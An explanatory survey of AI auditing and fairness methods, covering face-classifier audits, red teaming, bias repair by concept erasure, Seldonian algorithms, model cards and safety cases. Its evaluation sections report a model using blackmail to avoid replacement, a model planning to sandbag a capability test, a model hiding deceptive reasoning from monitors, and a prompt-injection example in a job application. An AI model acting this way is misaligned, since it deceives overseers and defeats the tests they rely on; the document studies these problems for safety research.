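These are error rates, so a company could have truthfully advertised an accuracy of 88% to 94% without mentioning that two of the products misclassified a third of darker-skinned women. Separate comparisons by sex and by skin type would also have hidden part of the problem, because Face++ made hardly any mistakes on darker-skinned men.

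The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the difference. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis using only South African portraits, which were of consistently good quality. The error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 24% and 36%.

In this kind of search, the auditors choose which failure to look for by deciding which task, groups and photographs to test. They finish once the product has classified every photograph. They need only the access that the company sells, but they learn only about the task and groups they chose. *Gender Shades*, for example, could not have revealed that a product did badly on older people.

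### What the companies fixed

The auditors had sent their findings to the three companies in December 2017, about two months before publication, without telling any company the others' results. They followed coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a computer security practice in which whoever finds a flaw gives the maker time to fix it before telling the public. IBM released a new version after 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ after about six months.

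Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. The gap between the highest and lowest group error rates had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. They also tested products from two companies that the first audit had left out, Amazon and the smaller Kairos. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. Neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

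This comparison suggests that naming companies puts pressure on them, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. IBM and Microsoft provide better evidence, because both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions. IBM's announcement also shows why outsiders should do the retesting. The company reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%.

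The improvement may not have gone far beyond the audited task. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. When the products guessed gender, the gap between the best and worst groups by October 2019 was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, which had both been publicly audited, and 19.1 for Clarifai, which had not. But when the products guessed age, the gaps for Microsoft and Amazon were both about 29 points. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may "overfit" their improvements to whatever an audit measures.

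Age is also harder to guess, and all three products were least accurate at it, so the large gaps don't prove that Microsoft and Amazon worked only on what the auditors had tested. Raji and colleagues also worry about the choice of task, because labelling faces as male or female can harm transgender and non-binary people even when the labels are accurate by the audit's standard. An audit that leads companies to perfect such a product may make it look more acceptable.

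### Red teaming and evaluations

Alignment researchers look for failures in two main ways. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, acting as an opponent or a careless user might. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. A red team testing the employer's hiring model might submit an application with a hidden instruction to award it full marks. Changing the applicant's name or comparing group averages would not reveal that weakness.

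People can try only so many messages, so developers also automate the search. In outline, one model writes test messages, the model being tested responds, and another program scores how bad each response is. The highest-scoring messages guide the next round. Such a search tends to keep finding variations on one failure, so developers also reward variety. Pei and colleagues combined disagreement with neuron coverage for a similar reason, since a search for disagreements alone might keep finding the same underlying fault. Automated red teaming also depends heavily on the scoring program. If the program scores "less committed" as a harmless description of a parent, the search will never report it.

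Some evaluations measure dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model knows enough biology to help somebody make a weapon. Others measure tendencies, such as whether a model deceives people or resists replacement. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4 believed that another model was about to replace it. In 84% of cases it used blackmail, threatening to reveal an extramarital affair. The testers constructed this situation, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the model would use blackmail in ordinary work.

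The developer, or an outside group working with it, usually decides which dangers to look for, but a red team has more freedom to follow up whatever it notices. Red teaming can require only the ability to send messages to the model, but some of the most important tests need an unreleased model, so outsiders need the company's permission to run them. Unlike an evaluation, which ends with its last question, red teaming has no natural end and often stops when time or money runs out or the release date arrives.

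### Models that recognise a test

All these tests rely on a model behaving the same way in tests as it will in use. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately undermined emissions tests by programming diesel cars to detect them and temporarily reduce pollution. Kovařík and colleagues worry that AI systems might detect tests without anybody programming them to, and then either behave well until the test is over or hide what they can do by deliberately doing badly, which is called sandbagging.

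In one example, Claude 3.7 was given a biology test and had access to documents stating that a high score would prevent its release. The model worked out the correct answers and planned to give some wrong ones to stay below the 50% limit. It then reasoned that this looked like a test of its ethics and submitted the correct answers, so the final score was accurate only because of that guess.

Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a company that thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is misaligned. If it is, it will write insecure code in 1% of tasks, at random. The company runs 1,000 tests and finds nothing wrong. A misaligned assistant would pass them all with a probability of $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, so the company can put the chance of misalignment at less than one in 20,000.

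Suppose that a misaligned assistant recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in all of those. It writes insecure code in one test in 10,000, so its chance of passing all 1,000 is about 90%. After a perfect result, the company should lower its estimate of the probability that the assistant is misaligned only from 50% to about 47.5%. The company would need 100,000 tests to be as confident as before. If the assistant recognised every test, no number of tests would help, although it might still write insecure code 100 times in its first 10,000 real tasks.

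One response is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. Antivirus companies do this with decoy computers, but some viruses try to recognise and avoid them, which has led to an arms race. Reading a model's written reasoning can also help, as it did when people learned of Claude's plan. But Kovařík and colleagues also describe an OpenAI model that developers penalised for deceptive reasoning, which learned to hide the signs of deception while continuing the behaviour. They therefore recommend that anyone who uses test results to argue that a system is safe should state what they assume the model knows and wants, in the form of a formal game between tester and model. Such a game cannot show what the model really knows, but it can reveal when a safety argument depends on the model never suspecting a test.

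Companies that sell face classifiers can suspect a test even though the classifiers cannot. Microsoft and Amazon knew which task the auditors had tested. A company that improves its classifier only on that task will mislead an auditor in much the same way as a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

### Standards and outside reports

Red teaming has no agreed standard, so its results are hard to compare. One team might spend an afternoon typing messages to the hiring model, and another might spend a month on it with help from its developers. Both could say they had red-teamed the model and found nothing serious. To judge either result, a reader needs to know what the team tried, how long it spent and what access it had.

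Red teamers have good reasons not to standardise their attacks. They are looking for failures that nobody has listed, and developers would prepare for a published list, as the audited companies may have done with gender classification. But these reasons don't apply to a standard for recording what a team did and when it decided to stop.

Raji and colleagues offer some support for checking the process as well as the result. They cite studies of tax audits in Australia and Malaysia in which auditors examined how companies prepared their accounts, not only the finished documents. Those companies became more compliant and paid more of their taxes. AI auditors would similarly ask how a company collected its data and which tests it ran. For instance, Raji and colleagues examined the celebrities whom two of the products could name and found that 74% of those on Clarifai's list were White, compared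 with 37% on Microsoft's, a difference that no accuracy score would have shown.

Khlaaf demands that evaluators be independent of industry, but companies control access to their models. Researchers who test a product without permission may break its terms of service, or even American law on computer misuse. Buolamwini and Gebru reduced this risk by testing services that companies already offered to software developers, and using them as a developer would.

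The disclosure procedure borrowed from computer security would suit language models in some respects, because it gives the company time to respond and sets a date by which the public will hear about the flaw. But many businesses may build products on the same language model, so a report that reaches only the model's developer could leave an employer unknowingly using a faulty hiring tool. Some flaws also cannot be fixed quickly, and publishing their details would help people exploit them.

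### How practitioners look for bias

At most companies that build AI products, staff have to find the failures themselves, without the help of a famous audit. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people at a large South American software company, held in the summer of 2024. They worked on four AI projects, including facial recognition and sign-language translation. By then researchers had published at least a hundred papers on fairness testing, many of which presented a tool.

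Little of this work had reached the interviewees. They mostly improvised, running a model, looking at the results, adjusting the model and trying again. They used general measures such as accuracy, although one pointed out that accuracy can hide poor performance when the data are unbalanced. The specific tools they mentioned were general-purpose ones, such as GPT and programs that generate artificial images. Several complained that suitable tools for testing AI did not exist or that they had no clear measures of bias.

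Some teams had developed their own rough versions of methods from the research literature. One team changed people's shirts, positions and hands in images, which is close to testing with pairs of inputs. They also showed the system people with different skin tones and watched how it responded. But they did not describe a rule for deciding which differences counted as faults or how many images were enough.

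Data scientists and programmers did most of this work. Professional testers sometimes suggested scenarios but had little part in the decisions, even though fairness-testing tools come from software testing research. Interviewees lacked data on under-represented groups, and many were short of time. One said that pressure for quick results "impaired the critical analysis of the bias".

The study covers a single company, the interviews lasted 15 to 25 minutes, and the researchers did not ask about particular tools, so it cannot show how many companies use them. But it suggests why a better search algorithm alone may change little. DeepXplore needs several comparable networks and full access to their internal calculations, and *Gender Shades* needed a new collection of portraits and a dermatologist. A team without the data or a few spare days will probably keep trying examples until the deadline.

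## Removing unwanted behaviour from a model

A programmer who traces a wrong payslip to a mistyped tax rate can correct that line of code. When a hiring model takes six points off for a name, the penalty comes from many weights that also contribute to useful predictions, so there is no single line to correct. To remove the penalty, developers have to change the training data, the training itself, the outputs, or the numbers the model calculates before it produces an output.

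### Changing the data, the training or the outputs

Fairness researchers sort remedies by the stage at which a developer applies them. Suppose the employer hired 60 of every 100 applicants from group A and 40 of every 100 from group B, and a developer wants to train a model on these decisions without reproducing the difference.

Pre-processing changes the data before training. For example, a dataset might have 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 60 hired from group A and 40 from group B. If hiring had not depended on the group, each group would have had 50 hires. The developer therefore gives each hired applicant from group B a weight of 50/40, or 1.25, and each hired applicant from group A a weight of 50/60, or 0.83. Rejected applicants get a weight of 0.83 in group B and 1.25 in group A, so both groups have the same hiring rate in the weighted data.

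In-processing changes the training objective. The developer can add a penalty for the gap between the groups' average scores, $\bar f_A$ and $\bar f_B$, to the usual average penalty for wrong predictions:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_w(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,\big|\bar f_A-\bar f_B\big|.$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller gap but usually makes the model less accurate at predicting the old decisions. If those decisions were prejudiced, the employer may not mind the lower accuracy.

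Post-processing changes how the employer uses the model's scores rather than the model itself, for example by requiring 80 points from group A and 76 from group B. This is quick and needs no access to the model. But the employer has to know each applicant's group, and American law forbids different cut-offs by race or sex in employment tests. Intervening at any stage requires first choosing a fairness measure, and people disagree about which one is right.

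Soremekun and colleagues found that researchers who treat fairness as a software property rarely used in-processing and mostly worked with altered inputs. Very few of these researchers tried to repair biased classifiers automatically, although other software engineers had spent years working on how to repair ordinary programs automatically.

### Training on feedback

Alignment researchers often want to change behaviour that nobody can express as a gap between two averages. No formula defines a tactful rejection letter, but most people can say which of two letters is more tactful. In training on human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. If the reward model gives outputs $a$ and $b$ the scores $r(a)$ and $r(b)$, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers $a$ is

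$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

When a reward model scores one output two points above another, the estimated chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring output is 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers can also have another language model make the comparisons used to train the reward model, typically by following written principles.

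Training with a reward model can reduce bad answers that nobody thought to list in advance. But the reward model is a proxy for what people want, and training can reinforce behaviour that it wrongly scores highly. People who compare two outputs at a time also cannot see a pattern that runs across thousands. They might approve every summary that calls a parent "less committed" without noticing that the phrase rarely appears in summaries about people without children.

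In hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, an instruction not to discriminate kept bias low until realistic details were added, which gives some evidence of how far developers' efforts carry over to new situations. Details about the company Meta made interview rates differ by 6% to 9% between Black and White candidates in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now old models. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when they also had to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in this last test because the newer model rejected nearly everybody.) The experiment does not separate the effect of training from that of the instruction, but it shows that the two together did not reliably prevent bias.

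### Removing a gender direction

Another way to repair a model is to edit its internal numbers. Karvonen and Marks did this with a method that developed from work on gender stereotypes in word embeddings. A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. An algorithm learns the vector from the words that appear near that word in a large collection of text. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors, and the differences between vectors can capture relationships. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

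Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, showed that the same arithmetic produces the stereotype in their title. They studied an embedding of 300 numbers per word, which its makers had trained on Google News. To find a gender direction, they took the differences within ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and calculated the main direction that these differences shared. They then removed that direction from words that should be neutral. If $w$ is the vector of a word and $g$ is the gender direction, with length 1, the new vector is

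$$w'=w-(w\cdot g)\,g.$$

The product $w\cdot g$ measures how far the word lies along the gender direction. As an example, suppose each word has two numbers instead of 300. Let $g=(0.6,\,0.8)$ point towards "female", and let "nurse" be $(1,\,0)$ and "doctor" be $(0.28,\,-0.96)$.

| | Nurse | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector $w$ | (1, 0) | (0.28, −0.96) |
| Gender component $w\cdot g$ | 0.6 | −0.6 |
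| Amount removed, $(w\cdot g)\,g$ | (0.36, 0.48) | (−0.36, −0.48) |
| New vector $w'$ | (0.64, −0.48) | (0.64, −0.48) |

The two words now have the same vector because they differed only in gender in this example. In a real embedding, they would still differ in the other 299 directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues then rescaled each new vector to length 1, which makes this one $(0.8,\,-0.6)$. They kept the gender component of words such as "queen", but adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that "babysit" was equally close to both.

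Ten people rated each of the embedding's 150 best "she–he" analogies before and after the change. The share in which most raters saw a gender stereotype fell from 19% to 6%. For the analogy "he is to doctor as she is to X", the embedding's result changed from "nurse" to "physician". The embedding did about as well as before on standard tests of word similarity.

### Bias in the remaining directions

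Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that editing word embeddings to remove gender bias mostly hid the bias. They took the 500 most "male" and 500 most "female" words from the original embedding, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition, and had an algorithm sort the edited vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A classifier trained on 1,000 edited vectors predicted the original associations of 4,000 other words with 89% accuracy.

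The reason is that the edit barely changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed such indirect bias, such as the closeness of "receptionist" to "softball", but had not measured how much of it remained across the vocabulary. They also pointed out that some of these similarities, like that between "mathematician" and "geometry", do not reflect bias. A résumé classifier trained on biased decisions could use even these, and Gonen and Goldberg warn that it might learn to favour men from stereotypical cues without using an explicitly gendered word.

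One response was to search for more directions. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict a word's gender association from a weighted sum of the numbers in its vector. They removed the direction the classifier relied on, trained another classifier on what was left, and repeated this 35 times. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, no better than guessing. A small neural network, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, still reached 85%.

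Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens or hundreds of directions. But Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a single projection, along the line between the average "male" vector and the average "female" one, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as repeated projection. The single projection disturbed the rest of the embedding less, although repeated projection did better on one test of stereotyped associations.

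### A proof for linear classifiers

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that one projection can be enough. The reason is that a group's average score from a linear classifier is the score of the group's average vector. If two groups have the same average vector, every linear classifier gives them the same average score, and the best linear prediction of the group doesn't use the vector. They also proved the converse, that if the averages differ, some linear classifier can do better than a prediction made without the vector. The classifiers that Ravfogel and colleagues trained usually pointed in a slightly different direction from the line between the averages, so each round removed only part of the difference.

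Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least. For two groups, write $d$ for the difference between their average vectors, $\mu$ for the overall average and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix, which records how widely the data spread in each direction. The edited vector is then

$$r(x)=x-\frac{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d}\;d.$$

LEACE moves every point along a single direction, but how far each point moves depends on the spread of the data. Suppose $d=(1,\,1)$ and the data have a variance of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, with no correlation. A right-angled projection like the one for "nurse", measured from the overall average, moves the points by a mean squared distance of 2.5. LEACE moves them by 1.6, and both methods make the group averages equal.

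Belrose and colleagues tested the method on vectors that the language model BERT had produced from short biographies. A classifier used these vectors to predict each person's profession, and bias was measured as the gap between how often it was right for men and for women. Editing the vectors reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, which reversed about two thirds of the improvement.

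The LEACE paper also uses the method, which came from fairness research, to find out what language models rely on. Erasing information about parts of speech from every layer of Meta's LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions did not raise it.

### Equal overall, unequal within a profession

The gap could return because LEACE equalises the averages for all women and all men, whereas the gap compares women and men within a profession. Suppose 80% of the women in the data are nurses and 20% are surgeons, and the reverse is true of the men. If one number in each vector averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons of either gender, it averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. An edit could bring both averages to 0.5 by lowering the number by 0.3 for women and raising it by 0.3 for men. Female nurses would then average 0.7 and male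 nurses 1.3, so a classifier that uses the number to recognise nurses would favour male nurses over female ones.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable when two such labels are associated. No edit can equalise the averages both overall and within each profession unless it destroys the linear information about profession. The two aims correspond to different fairness measures, so choosing an edit also means choosing a fairness measure.

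In one test on images, he and colleagues used vectors of chest X-rays, which hospitals might share so that others can train models to detect a collapsed lung. They applied LEACE to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. An attacker who saw only the edited vectors did worse than somebody who guessed from the diagnosis alone, so an ordinary audit would have found nothing wrong. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A modified version of LEACE that equalises averages within each diagnosis restored most of the lost accuracy and leaked about as little as the original, though fitting it requires data labelled for both diagnosis and chest tube. Ravfogel and colleagues had already seen the difficulty in 2020, and in their experiments on professions they trained each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

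### From word vectors to hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks applied a relative of these methods to whole language models. In every layer, they found the direction that separates the average activations (the model's intermediate numbers) for one race or gender from those for the other. Instead of removing the component along that direction, they set it to $b$, the midpoint between the two groups:

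$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-b)\,u.$$

Here $v$ is the activation and $u$ is the direction. With $b=0$ this is the formula that Bolukbasi and colleagues used. The midpoint matters because the two groups may both lie far from zero. If they average 40 and 42, 41 is a normal value for the model but zero is not. In early trials, removing the component outright severely damaged one family of models, Gemma-3.

The edit carried over surprisingly well to new material. Karvonen and Marks calculated its directions from short artificial scenarios, then tested it on real résumés and new company descriptions. They also removed the applicants' names and added membership of a college alumni group. The models favoured graduates of two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, over those of Georgetown and Emory. The edit greatly reduced this bias, even though its directions came from explicit signs of race.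 It lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

Nguyen and Tan, whose 2025 study Karvonen and Marks cite, were less successful. They erased racial information from two smaller models but removed only about half the bias, and their repair worked poorly when the prompt was reworded. Karvonen and Marks used four open models and two categories each of race and gender, so their success may not extend to disability or age. An employer that rents a closed model cannot make the edit.

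### Who had the method first

The search for meaningful directions and components inside a model is now part of mechanistic interpretability, whose researchers try to work out the algorithms in a neural network much as a programmer might reconstruct a program without its source code. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term in 2020 for work on image models. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write in *Mechanistic?* that when the new field turned to language models, language-processing researchers had already been studying the insides of such models since at least 2016 and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. The newcomers, many of whom came from the alignment community, mostly shared their findings on forums and seldom cited this earlier work.

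Language-processing researchers complained on social media that the newcomers would "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe link the "steering vectors" that alignment researchers add to a model's activations to the older arithmetic with word vectors. An even clearer case of rediscovery is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which of them affect the output. Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability, credited it to a 2022 paper, but two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. One of them, Jesse Vig and colleagues, was studying gender bias.

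Nanda conceded part of the criticism at a panel in 2023. His field had begun to publish at general machine-learning conferences but not at specialised language venues, where a rule on preprints had discouraged submissions. Some alignment researchers had also argued against publishing at all, for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the older tradition, credit the newcomers with original findings and with making the subject popular. They also thought alignment researchers might eventually lose interest. Transformer later reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work.

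The spread of concept erasure between the fields is better documented. Shauli Ravfogel led the 2020 work on repeated projection and was one of the researchers who publicly complained about uncredited precedents. He also co-wrote the LEACE paper with Nora Belrose, who later co-wrote the paper describing the method that Karvonen and Marks used. Karvonen and Marks cite this history and explain that they had to adapt the earlier methods, which edited one summary vector for a whole text and needed labels that rarely exist for each word a modern language model processes.

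### A guarantee about behaviour

The proof behind LEACE concerns what a linear classifier can read from a set of vectors, but an employer would probably prefer a guarantee about the model's decisions. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to provide such a guarantee. Yuriy Brun, the software-testing researcher who helped create Themis, was a co-author. The team called its algorithms "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels.

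The user defines a measure of harm, $g$, which is above zero when a model's behaviour is unacceptable, and chooses a tolerated probability of failure, $\delta$. If $D$ is the training data and $a(D)$ is what the algorithm returns, then

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The algorithm may also return "No Solution Found", which counts as harmless. A typical Seldonian algorithm uses one part of the data to choose a promising model and the other part to calculate how bad $g$ could plausibly be for that model. Suppose the employer wants the average prediction errors for women and men to differ by no more than 0.05, with 95% confidence. If the gap in the second part of the data is 0.02, with a standard error of 0.01, the true gap is probably below 0.04, and the algorithm returns the model. With a quarter of the data, the standard error would double, the true gap could be about 0.06, and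 the algorithm would not return a model.

UMass' overview *AI Safety* describes a test on the records of 43,303 students. Three standard algorithms predicted university grades from entrance exams, and their average errors for women and men differed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, to the women's disadvantage. Seldonian algorithms kept the difference within 0.05 and always found a solution. The user only has to know how to recognise the harm, not which weights cause it. For example, a medical researcher could mark the records in which a patient's blood sugar fell too low, and the algorithm would avoid changes to an insulin pump that made this more frequent.

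The guarantee covers only $g$, so it depends on how the user defines and measures the harm. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the work, gives a simple numerical example. Applicants in group A have an average aptitude of 1, those in group B have an average of −1, and the quality of a résumé equals aptitude plus random noise. The most accurate prediction is two thirds of the résumé's quality. On average, it underestimates group A by a third of a point and overestimates group B by the same amount, even though the algorithm has no data on group membership. The user could define harm as a gap in average errors or as a gap in average predictions.

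| Model | Gap in average error | Gap in average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate prediction from the résumé | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Perfect knowledge of aptitude | 0 | 2 |
| Same prediction for everybody | 2 | 0 |

The two gaps always add up to at least 2, so a model that is perfectly fair by one definition is as unfair by the other as any model in the table. An employer who required both gaps to be below 0.05 would almost never get a model.

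The guarantee also assumes that future applicants resemble those in the data, and that the data record what the employer cares about. An employer can't observe aptitude directly, so might use supervisors' ratings instead. If supervisors rate one group half a point too low, the algorithm can return a model that matches the ratings with 95% confidence but underestimates that group's aptitude by half a point on average.

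## Documents that justify releasing a system

A Seldonian algorithm can return no model when the evidence is too weak. For most AI systems, people have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and they usually rely on documents. Fairness researchers contributed the model card, a short description of a model for anyone who might use it or be affected by it. AI companies have expanded the model card into the much longer system card. Companies and governments also adopted the safety case from nuclear, rail and aviation engineering. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

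### From two pages to more than two hundred

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at the fairness conference in January 2019, proposes that every released model come with one or two pages on what it is for and how well it works, much as an electronic component comes with a datasheet. The card has nine fields and should report results for separate groups of people and for combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, the paper describes a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The court reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it employed many women and many Black people, but the women were White secretaries and the Black employees were men in the factory.

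Mitchell and colleagues' first example of a model card was for a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program classified a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A model card accompanies a model after a review has found that the likely benefits outweigh the risks, so it isn't meant for deciding whether to release the model. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's integrity.

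Model cards spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyses 32,000 of them and lists tools from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the US Census Bureau for writing them. AI companies now publish system cards with their new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) has more than 200 pages and covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter safeguards in Fable and looser ones in Mythos.

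| Field | Smile detector, 2018 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developers, version, type of network | Developer, versions, date up to which the model has knowledge |
| Intended use | Fun applications, such as adding cartoon smiles; not for detecting emotion | A policy on prohibited and high-risk uses |
| Factors | Age and gender | Often the product version and its instructions; groups of people in a bias test |
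| Metrics | Four error rates | Different measures for each test, and thresholds for dangerous capabilities |
| Evaluation data | Part of a public collection of celebrity photographs | Public tests and the company's own |
| Training data | Another part of the same collection | One paragraph on a "proprietary mix" of sources |
| Quantitative analyses | Error rates for each combination of age and gender | Results of dozens of tests |
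| Ethical considerations | The photographs show public figures | Long sections on misuse, mental health and other subjects |
| Caveats and recommendations | No data on skin type; only two genders | Spread throughout the document |

Documents for general-purpose models still have an intended-use field, but it mainly describes what customers must not do. An employer who wants to use a model to rank payroll clerks can check that Anthropic's policy allows it, but permission doesn't mean that Anthropic tested the model for that task.

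Coverage of results by demographic group has shrunk the most. The card's standard test of demographic bias, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, takes up three pages. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks which of them was forgetful. In the ambiguous version, the correct answer is "unknown". A longer version supplies the evidence needed to answer. Mythos 5.1 answered 100% of the ambiguous questions and 89.9% of the longer ones correctly. A second score, which is positive if the model's mistakes lean towards stereotypes and negative if they lean away, was 0.03% on the ambiguous questions and −0.91% on the longer ones.

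These are good results, but each figure combines age, race, gender, disability and social class. A lean towards stereotypes about disability could offset a lean away from stereotypes about race without the reader knowing. The change is partly for technical reasons. A smile detector has one task, so its error rate for older men has a clear meaning, whereas a language model has a different error rate for every task. But the questions are about particular groups, so this doesn't explain why the tables leave out the separate scores for each characteristic.

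Most of the additions cover alignment researchers' concerns. Anthropic devotes 31 pages to catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons and the automation of AI research, and 49 to alignment, including whether the model deceives people or evades monitoring. Another 27 pages cover the model's welfare. The smile detector's card helps a reader decide whether to use a model, whereas Anthropic uses much of the system card to defend its decision to release one.

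### A safety case for the hiring tool

A safety case has three parts. The claim states what is supposed to be true of the system in a particular use, the evidence consists of test results and other facts, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers usually divide the main claim into smaller ones so that a reviewer can see which claim each piece of evidence supports.

Suppose the employer wants to claim that, in fewer than 1% of applications over the next year, the applicant's first name will decide whether they reach the shortlist. The supplier has switched off the model's random variation, so the same application always gets the same score.

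| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The rate is below 1% for applications like those in the test | A tester changed the name on 500 applications, and no shortlisting decision changed |
| Next year's applications and instructions will be like those in the test | The tester used last year's applications and the recruiter's own instructions |
| The employer will use the same model that the tester tested | The contract forbids the supplier to change the model without a new test |

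The argument is that the main claim follows if all three supporting claims are true. The first is well supported, because if the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no changes in 500 independent tests would be $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%.

The second claim is much weaker. Karvonen and Marks found that bias could return when they told a model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. If the recruiter adds that instruction in March, the test results remain accurate but no longer support the main claim. Kovařík and colleagues' calculation for a coding assistant also relied on the claim that the assistant could not recognise a test. Writing down such supporting claims gives a reviewer something specific to challenge. Somebody also has to decide whether the main claim is good enough, because 1% of 3,000 applications is 30 people.

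### Failure modes and unsafe control actions

A safety case is only as good as the search for things that could go wrong, which safety engineers call hazard analysis. In one standard method, Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA), engineers work out how each part of a design could fail and what would happen next. They traditionally rate each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the three ratings.

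For example, the hiring tool might fail to read scanned CVs and score them all zero. The employer could rate this failure 6 for severity, 5 for frequency and 9 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 270. If the tool displayed an error message instead, the difficulty of detection would fall to 1 and the product to 30. The employer should therefore deal with the silent failure first, although both affect the same applicants.

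System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from control actions, the decisions and commands that people or machines use to steer a system. An action can be unsafe if it happens in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, doesn't happen when needed, or ends too soon or too late. If a recruiter rejects everybody outside the top twenty before a hiring tool has scored the late applications, some applicants lose their chance even though every part of the tool works. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) considers how STPA and failure mode and effects analysis could help machine-learning developers prevent social harms.

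Khlaaf argues that failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a poor choice for AI. It was designed for hardware, whose parts wear out or break at random, at rates engineers can measure. Software failures come from the design and recur whenever the same conditions arise, so a part's failure rate means little. Checking one part at a time also misses harms that arise from the whole system. She recommends methods for whole systems, such as the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, together with a precise description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Engineers of driverless cars call that description an operational design domain. It could cover roads and weather for a car, or job types, languages and file formats for a hiring tool.

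### An engineering audit at a fairness conference

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues presented FMEA at the fairness conference three years before Khlaaf's criticism. Most of the team worked at Google. They wanted companies to examine a system before launch, because outside auditors cannot see its training data and usually arrive after it has harmed people. To their knowledge, nobody had yet used FMEA to look for ethical risks in large commercial AI systems.

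The SMACTR auditing framework has five stages. In scoping, the auditors examine the system's planned use and its likely effects on society. In mapping, they interview the people building the system and begin a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists ways the system could fail. In artifact collection, they gather artifacts, including model cards and similar documents about the data, and create any that are missing. In testing, they try to provoke the listed failures. In reflection, they compare the results with the company's declared principles and produce a plan for reducing the risks.

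The auditors keep all of this in a design history file, an idea from medical devices. American law requires the makers of these devices to keep records showing that they controlled the design process. The file lets someone reconstruct later who decided what, and on what evidence. The model card is therefore only one of many documents in the file.

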